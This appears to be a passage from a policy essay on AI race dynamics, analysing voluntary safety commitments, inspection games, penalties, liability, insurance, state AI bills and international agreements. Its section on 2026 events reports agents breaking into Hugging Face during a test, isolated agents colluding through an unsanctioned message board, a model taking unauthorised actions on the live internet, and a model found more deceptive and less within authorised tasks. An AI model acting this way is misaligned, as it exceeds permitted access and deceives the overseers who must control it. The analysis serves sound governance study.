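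These conditions still leave room for much weaker safeguards. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that blocking only 60% would add little to the overall risk, and its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for every company with a similar clause.

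Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the stricter industry-wide recommendations only in certain situations. The first two situations involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

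| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

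The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, but doesn't promise to.

A company that follows this policy treats the race as a coordination game, so it needs to know what its rivals are doing. The second row requires "strong evidence" about every close competitor, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The promise may never take effect unless companies have some way to verify their rivals' precautions.

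### Promises that companies have changed

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause dangerous AI development in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

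GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about the future, including the commitment to pause and a security standard designed to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. That standard became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a published list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

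People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that the old policy read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant it to depend on others, it could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regarded the commitments as broken, and that some concluded such promises from any company were worthless.

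On enforcement, the critics have the stronger argument. Whether or not Anthropic broke its word, a rival or a government that had relied on the pause commitment would have lost it just as models were becoming more dangerous. But the change was public and embarrassing, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises.

Other, smaller changes have both loosened and tightened commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists four minor failures to comply with the first version of the company's policy. In one, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed one security standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders. But in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the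 company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI has changed its framework too. In the 2025 version, it stopped tracking persuasion, on the grounds that the risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks, but it still referred readers to the 2025 framework. By then, it had introduced safeguards that went well beyond that document. This was better than falling short of the written commitment, but it left outsiders without an up-to-date standard for judging the safeguards.

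### The break-ins and slowdowns of 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on who should slow development. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause and said it would help build systems for one. OpenAI said democratic governments should decide the rules, "not private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic said the model had continued to treat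 its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies partly blamed their training methods, which can reward a model for completing a task in harmful ways.

At the end of July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei, two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The two companies were therefore asking for government help in addition to their own voluntary commitments.

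On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra had stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

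At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models, in its case for several weeks. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

Amodei published his first call to slow frontier AI development later that month. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it. In the replies White describes, only Altman made a definite promise, which was that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down.

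On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and stayed less reliably within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

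Anthropic then delayed its next model on November 30. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. This presumably gives the company time to find faults in a model before using it to help build the next one. If Anthropic finished three such models a year, the waits would total six weeks, but its researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during that time.

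### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI says that securing its research systems in 2026 caused "great cost and delays". It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company that spent $1 billion running models would spend about $200 million more on monitoring them. OpenAI and Anthropic also both interrupted training that year while competing closely with each other. Both companies took more care than the careless teams in Han and colleagues' model of a short race.

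OpenAI's decision on Astra is the best evidence that a promise itself made a difference. The company had said in advance what it would do if a model reached the Critical level. When the test results were uncertain, it could easily have waited for clearer evidence, but it acted on the more cautious interpretation and slowed down. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without the promise.

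Ordinary self-interest could explain most of the other slowdowns. A company whose agents break into other businesses can lose customers and face lawsuits, and Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. The summer's events probably led the companies to expect more damage to themselves from an accident. These events show that companies react when an accident threatens them directly, but they are weaker evidence of how companies would treat a danger that fell mainly on outsiders.

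Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence of concern for others because no incident forced it. But how much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Investors did not punish the company on the day, and the effect on the race may be slight. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and development elsewhere continue.

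The estimate measures only lost speed, but how Anthropic uses the time may do more good. Even if the 100 or more employees it moved to safety projects stayed for only six weeks, they would contribute over 11 person-years of work. Whether that matters more than the estimated two or three days depends on how much useful safety work is held up by a lack of people.

The slowdowns were also easy to reverse, because the companies chose when each one began, what it covered and when it would end. They seem to have disclosed their summer training pauses only afterward. A rival can't match a pause it doesn't know about, so these pauses could not have started the kind of mutual slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe. An OpenAI researcher, widely believed to be behind the pseudonym Roon, suggested on X that next time the companies should slow down before an accident instead of after one.

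It is harder to show that the restraint depended on rivals. Anthropic promises less in its policy than it did in 2025, yet it paused training twice in the months after weakening the policy, and no public account suggests that it waited for OpenAI to go first. The written policies are more conditional than the behaviour has been so far. They probably matter most for a longer slowdown, when a company would risk losing its position. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission, but outsiders have no good way to measure how much it gave up.

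The companies don't claim that voluntary restraint is enough. Anthropic argues that one company can set an example but can't make the industry safe, and that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether each developer has made a good case for safety. In September it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. OpenAI wants governments to make the rules, though it also promised in a statement on AI policy to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". These positions are convenient for companies that would rather not slow down alone, but companies that honestly believe they are in a coordination game would also be expected to hold them. The companies' actions so far don't clearly show which explanation is right.

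The record suggests that leading companies will voluntarily accept delays of weeks, especially after a scare, but it contains no clear case of a company accepting a delay of many months while a close rival kept going.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators were the precaution that spread most easily. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September without waiting for anyone else, Altman promised the same within days, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. This is a good example of the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, though the step was fairly easy because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down much.

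Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or not considered urgent. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. An outside evaluator looking for gaps might have questioned that earlier, but could also have made the same misjudgement as the staff.

The evaluators' independence still depends on the company. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks the reviewers of its risk reports to publish their findings and lets them criticise the company's conduct, within limits on confidential information. But Anthropic wrote those terms and can change them. White also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, around the time it was promising more access to evaluators. A company may have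 good reasons for preferring one tester to another, but if it can choose its testers, an evaluator who expects to lose access over harsh findings has a reason to be lenient.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from the treatment of sentencing software in American courts to the European Union's AI law. Rost rates voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six, even though they are the main form of governance for the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the problem Rost identifies is clear. An evaluator can tell a company, and perhaps the public, that the company has broken its promise, but has no power to stop a training run.

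### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Older industries have tried both promises and inspection. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to commit to environmental and safety principles. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the principles.

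King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had probably joined to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Their comparison can't prove that joining made any company perform worse, since the companies that joined already differed from the others.

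Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored an average of 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members are also the largest and most closely watched developers, so the difference doesn't show that joining an industry body makes companies keep their promises.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced inspectors to every American nuclear plant, rates each one and shares the ratings with the heads of the other operating companies. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor rating has to face colleagues who know that an accident at one plant could close them all. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs the company money.

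Even this was not always enough without a regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. The institute sent the owner a damning letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

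AI companies now have something like the institute's inspectors, and since July 2026 they have seen how one company's accident can bring suspicion on the rest. They lack a regulator that can shut down a dangerous project, and competition makes their task harder than the nuclear operators' was. In the 1980s, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator could spend an extra month on repairs without losing customers and share what it had learned without helping a competitor.

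## Inspections, penalties, liability and binding agreements

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order the Peach Bottom plant to close. Most enforcement is less direct. The company still decides how careful to be, and the authority tries to make carelessness less attractive.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people deciding whether to break a rule weigh what they would gain against the punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A developer that reasons this way takes a precaution when

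q × F > g,

where q is the chance that inspectors detect a skipped precaution, F is the penalty and g is what the developer gains by skipping it.

In the short race with s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, a team gains 0.1 per round by skipping precautions if its rival is careful and 0.3 if its rival is careless. If inspectors catch one careless team in four, the penalty must exceed 0.4 to deter a team whose rival is careful and 1.2 to deter one whose rival is careless.

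| Chance of detection | Penalty needed when the rival is careful | Penalty needed when the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

These amounts are per round, on a scale where the prize in a careful race is worth 1 a round. If the prize is $100 billion and a careful race takes 100 rounds, each unit is $1 billion a round, and a careless race lasts about 67 rounds. With one-in-four detection, a penalty of about $27 billion for the whole race would keep a careful industry careful, but it would take about $80 billion to reform a careless one. Lawmakers can therefore set a much smaller penalty if they act before rivals start cutting corners, although that is also when they have the least evidence that a penalty is needed.

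Penalties this large may be more than a company can pay. Suppose the most a regulator can do is confiscate everything a careless team has won. If the rival is careful, this deters carelessness once the chance of detection is above 17%. If the rival is careless, a careful team earns nothing, so a team does better by being careless if it has even a small chance of keeping its winnings. Confiscation then works only if detection is certain.

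Barring a careless team from the race works better than confiscating its profits, because a careful rival can then win the prize. A careful team with a careless rival would expect to earn q per round, compared with 0.3(1 − q²) if it were careless too, so care is the better choice once q is above about 28%. A regulator that can block a release may therefore be able to reform a careless industry when one that can only confiscate profits could not, but it has to catch the careless team before the damage is done.

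Fines for each violation have a different weakness, because a single violation can decide the race. In a race of a hundred rounds, a team that skips precautions once gains half a step on a rival that never does, and wins. At p = 0.6, skipping once carries an accident risk of 0.6% and raises the team's expected share of a $100 billion prize from $50 billion to about $99 billion. If one violation in four is detected, the fine would have to be almost $200 billion, twice the prize, to deter it.

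### Giving inspectors a reason to inspect

So far we have assumed a fixed chance of detection, but inspectors choose how hard to look. An inspection takes money and effort, and an agency that finds nothing gets little credit. If every developer were careful, the agency would be tempted to stop inspecting, and developers would then be tempted to skip precautions. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

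Suppose an inspection costs the agency $10 million and always reveals a skipped precaution, and finding a violation is worth $100 million to the agency in public credit or avoided blame. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The agency inspects with probability g/F, where g is the developer's gain from skipping precautions and F is the penalty if caught, which leaves the developer indifferent between taking precautions and skipping them. The developer skips precautions 10% of the time ($10 million divided by $100 million), which leaves the agency indifferent about inspecting.

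If the developer gains 0.1 by skipping precautions and the penalty is 0.4, the agency inspects 25% of the time. If lawmakers quadruple the penalty, the agency saves money by inspecting only about 6% of the time, but the developer still skips precautions 10% of the time, so no one is safer. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling what the agency gains by finding a violation, would halve the number of violations.

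This result depends on the agency deciding each time whether to inspect. If a law fixes the rate of inspections, or puts evaluators permanently inside the companies, a higher penalty does deter carelessness.

New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This should help, because a team with no other job has more reason to look for violations. But the public will see little of what the state learns, because developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, has a similar exemption. Secrecy protects security details and may make companies more candid, but it also makes it harder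 for voters to notice when an agency ignores the reports it receives.

### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

Rivals can do some of the enforcing themselves. A sanction that stops both teams lets care spread throughout the dilemma zone, as Han and colleagues found, but weaker ones achieve less. If a careful team slows itself and its careless rival by z steps per round, their condition for care to spread becomes, in a race of many rounds,

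p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2z).

When s = 1.5, a sanction of 0.75 steps lowers the selection boundary from 0.78 to 0.67. A sanction of one step lowers it to 0.60, but stops the careful team's own progress.

Some sanctions slow the careful team much less than they slow its rival. Suppose a sanction slows the careful team by 0.3 steps per round and the careless team by one step, so their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5. The careful team then wins the race, and its strategy spreads whatever the accident risk. This raises the teams' welfare at p = 0.6 but lowers it at p = 0.2, which is in the innovation zone.

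Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, which arises when sanctions are easy to impose and have a large effect. But their measure includes only effects on the teams. If the harm to outsiders were large enough, the same sanction would do good.

A careful team can also reward another careful team, for instance by sharing knowledge or lending staff, which slows the giver and speeds up the recipient. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the giver loses 1.5 steps per round and the recipient gains three. Careful teams that give this help are risk-dominant over careless teams above p = 0.44, compared with 0.78 for careful teams that don't. But careful teams that accept help and give none do even better, so helpers remain rare. Helpers mainly convert a careless population to being careful. Careful teams that give no help then replace them, and carelessness can return.

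In the simulations, rewards did not discourage useful risk-taking in the innovation zone, and sanctions usually reduced carelessness in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and strong sanctions once it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines. But the rewards in their example quadruple the speed of a recipient that gives nothing back, and AI companies are unlikely to help competitors that much. Help on that scale could also make development outpace safety work.

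### Commitments that developers can refuse

Penalties can also be limited to developers that have agreed to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each pair of teams first decides whether to commit to precautions, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A team that breaks it faces a penalty from its partner or from an institution, while a team that refused to commit can skip precautions without penalty.

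The scheme works because willing teams also skip precautions if the other team refuses to commit, so a team that refuses can no longer take the prize from a careful rival. At p = 0.6, a willing team and a refusing team each expect 0.3 when they meet, while two willing teams expect 0.5 each, so commitments spread. At p = 0.2, two careless teams earn more than two committed ones, so teams learn to refuse. Neither outcome requires a regulator to measure the risk first. If committing costs nothing, teams switch from refusing to committing at p = 0.33, which is exactly the welfare boundary.

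The penalty still has to stop teams from cheating after they commit. If an institution slows a cheating team by one step per round, that team moves only half a step per round and its honest partner wins. If the institution slows it by only half a step, the cheating team matches the honest team's speed but keeps the half-step lead it gained in the first round, so it still wins. In the simulations, the weaker penalty was less effective in the dilemma zone.

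When precautions mainly protect the public, two selfish developers would refuse to commit, so only a compulsory rule would work. Larger groups are also harder to bind. If five developers had to agree unanimously, one refusal would release the other four. Han and colleagues modelled only pairs and left larger groups for later research.

California's SB 53 partly resembles this scheme. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer must publish a framework, and it can rewrite that framework.

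### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability lets developers decide which precautions are worthwhile and makes them pay for the results. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of new models. The European Union's new strict liability rules apply from December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer was not at fault.

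The $100 million round of testing described earlier cuts the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points but saves the developer only $20 million. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and courts would reliably make it pay up to its full value, the testing saves it $1 billion and is clearly worthwhile. If courts would do so after only one accident in ten, the saving falls to about $118 million, barely more than the testing costs.

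Liability therefore works best when courts can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. It deters less when an accident is so large that the company can't pay the full damages, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In the short race it adds no deterrence, because an accident already destroys everything the careless team has won. Strict liability is also weaker here than a negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care owes nothing.

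Courts could deter larger accidents by making companies pay for near misses. If an accident did $100 million in damage but could easily have done $2 trillion, the award could include part of the harm the company had risked, and the company would still exist to pay it. But judges would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and the company could reasonably dispute almost any figure.

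### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a distant, uncertain loss into an annual bill. If premiums match expected payouts, the testing in the example cuts the annual premium by $1 million for every $1 billion of cover. The testing already saves the developer $20 million by reducing its own expected losses, so the developer would need at least $80 billion of liability cover for the testing to pay for itself within a year. That is four times the roughly $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers would provide for one company.

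Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. If an insurer covered the developer's own $20 billion loss and charged the same premium with or without the testing, the testing would save the developer nothing.

Trout describes how insurers can counter this by making customers bear part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, inspecting customers and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But insurers sometimes do the opposite: some have set premiums too low to win customers, and others have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information.

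Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Such cover is unlikely to appear without a law, so Trout proposes making it compulsory for catastrophic risks only. Developers would have to use a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), and could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the proposal, but the American nuclear industry's use of inspection ratings to set premiums gives the proposal some support.

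If five developers each pledged $20 billion to a mutual insurer, it could provide $100 billion of cover, enough to make the testing worthwhile. Each developer would also have a reason to inspect the others, because it would help to pay for their accidents. But $100 billion is only 5% of a $2 trillion loss, and no insurer could pay a claim after human extinction. Insurers could also set prices badly wrong, since they have no record of such accidents. An insurer that put the yearly risk at 1% when it was 5% would collect only a fifth of what it needed.

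### What existing laws can charge

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

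In the earlier testing example, a developer that skips the $100 million round of testing comes out $80 million ahead, so if it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, only a fine of more than $320 million would deter it. In the earlier example of a short race for a $100 billion prize, it takes a fine of about $27 billion to keep a team careful.

| Law | Largest fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue | Share of the $320 million needed | Share of the $27 billion needed |
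|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 470% | 6% |

The European fine is large enough to enforce an ordinary precaution, but none of the three fines would matter much to a company that thought it could win the race by skipping a precaution. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market. That figure is an upper limit on revenue, not profit, but New York's largest fine is one ten-millionth of it. The RAISE Act's definition of a catastrophic risk includes an incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage, a thousand times the largest fine for a first violation.

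The comparison is a little unfair to the American laws, which mainly require companies to publish and report information. Filing a report costs little, so a small fine may be enough to make a company do it, and a lawsuit from an attorney general would also embarrass the company. These laws can considerably raise the chance of detection but add very little to the penalty.

### Amodei's principles and California's bills

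Amodei proposed stronger legislation on November 30, 2026, that would make carelessness easier to detect. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its five principles. Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside each company would have almost the same access as employees.

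The government could also block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In the short race, this power did better than confiscation. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The last two principles would limit speed directly. One would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The other would set rules for how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei still opposes a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the rules to be compulsory because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

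A week later, California legislators introduced two bills that address many of the same issues. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could suspend the training, use or release of a model. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement".

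SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, would mainly regulate the pace of AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main limits, which would begin on April 1, 2027. A developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year could use only a set share of its computing power for that research. It would also have to wait a set time before using a new model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting time.

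In the short race, limits like these reduce the speed advantage, s. At p = 0.6, cutting s from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the payoff from cheating on a careful rival from 0.6 to 0.44, below the 0.5 from taking care. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a team still does better to be careless if its rival is careless. If s fell to 1, a careless team could only tie with a careful one, and taking care would be better whatever the rival did. Because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, a small loophole could undo much of the benefit of a speed limit.

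Lifland and colleagues find several loopholes in SB 27, although they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a company might do its research with newer, smaller models. It might also let startups do the research with its models and then adopt the results.

Verification is also slow. Developers would have to publish reports on their use of computing power, but independent checks would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits. The regulator could not audit them before then. In the faster-moving version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, restraint could survive only if violations were detected within one to seven months. Employees might expose a violation sooner than an audit would, but the long wait for independent checks is a serious weakness in a rule meant to reassure rivals.

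The fines in SB 27 could be far larger than those in force today. The maximum per violation per day is $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, enough to deter a developer from skipping the $100 million round of testing. If legislators set the share at 1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $500 million a day, and its fines would reach the $27 billion from the short race in less than two months.

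Newsweek describes a draft federal bill that would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models.

### Capture, over-regulation and foreign rivals

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. One worry, shared even by people who want regulation, is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no rules are necessary but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in the California bills apply only to frontier developers and would therefore put them at a disadvantage.

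This is a good answer to the fear that the rules would crush startups, but the rules could still protect whichever frontier developer is ahead. Suppose SB 27 limited research to 20% of a company's computing power. A developer with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, while a rival with half a million could use 100,000. Both would slow down, but the leader would still have twice as many chips for research. Limiting every company to the same number of chips would narrow the gap, and the leader would presumably like that less. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by setting such limits themselves and publishing their reasons.

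In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks objects that regulation is unnecessary, leaves safety to the developers, and says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". If the accident risk is low, compulsory precautions may cost more than they save, but some forms of enforcement would still cost little. Incident reports are cheap, a company pays under liability rules only if it causes harm, and an agency can relax a speed limit as evidence improves.

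Strict limits on research are harder to defend in this way because their drawbacks are immediate. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year earlier, fearing that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz changed position because of a belief that AI might start to improve itself within a year. Someone who thinks this unlikely could reasonably still oppose the bill.

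Critics also worry that American rules would slow only American companies and let China catch up. Stanton reports that Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with restrictions on China. The United States would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off remote access to data centres. Companies would guard their models better and crack down on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

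These measures could give American developers more time before a foreign rival catches up. Suppose the developers are nine months ahead and new rules halve their speed. A rival at full speed would catch up in 18 months. If the measures cut the rival's speed by a quarter, it would need 36 months. The lead would still run out eventually, so a longer slowdown needs the rival's agreement.

### Agreements between states

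Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety and praises the White House for setting up a hotline for the two governments to report incidents. A hotline may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow down.

No higher authority can fine a state that breaks a promise. Han and colleagues point to treaties on climate, timber and fisheries, where compliance has been hard to monitor and enforce because the members are sovereign. States have to check on each other, and their main peaceful penalty is to withhold something the other side values. Becker's condition still applies, but F is now the value of the cooperation that a cheating state would lose. At p = 0.6 with a one-in-four chance of detection, a state with a careful rival would be deterred only if it stood to lose trade or shared technology worth more than 0.4 per round.

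Withdrawing cooperation hurts both sides, which makes threatening to do it less believable. Han and colleagues' model is somewhat reassuring, because in it a severe sanction can help safety precautions spread even if it slows both teams equally. But a government has to be willing to accept the harm to its own side when it carries out the threat.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. They did this without a higher authority over them. When the United States later accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, no court could enforce the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

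AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a copy of a model fits on a few disks. But companies need large data centres to train the biggest models, and those centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check how operators use them. The small-model loophole in SB 27 would be a problem here too. As training methods improve, a state could do more with fewer chips, so the parties to an agreement would need to revise its limits regularly.

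False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose monitoring has an 80% chance of catching a violation in a given month and a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is none. If a state cheats in one month out of ten, about 36% of alarms are false. If two honest states promised to race forever after the first alarm, and only one of them was monitored, they would have a 46% chance of ending their agreement by mistake within a year.

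If states acted only when a second, independent and equally reliable check confirmed the first, about 3% of confirmed alarms would be false, but states would catch only 64% of violations instead of 80%. Such errors are a reason to start with reversible responses, such as suspending trade in chips for a few months, and to keep a return to racing as a last resort.

An agreement also has to attract members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, giving them a reason to join. An AI agreement could restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips in the same way, since only a few companies can make them.

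A binding agreement could also take effect only once all the main rivals had signed, like the voluntary commitments in Han and colleagues' model. No state would then have to be careful alone, and none could stay out and exploit the others' caution. But each main rival would have a veto, and the one least worried about an accident would have the least reason to sign.

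## Judging which zone a real AI race is in

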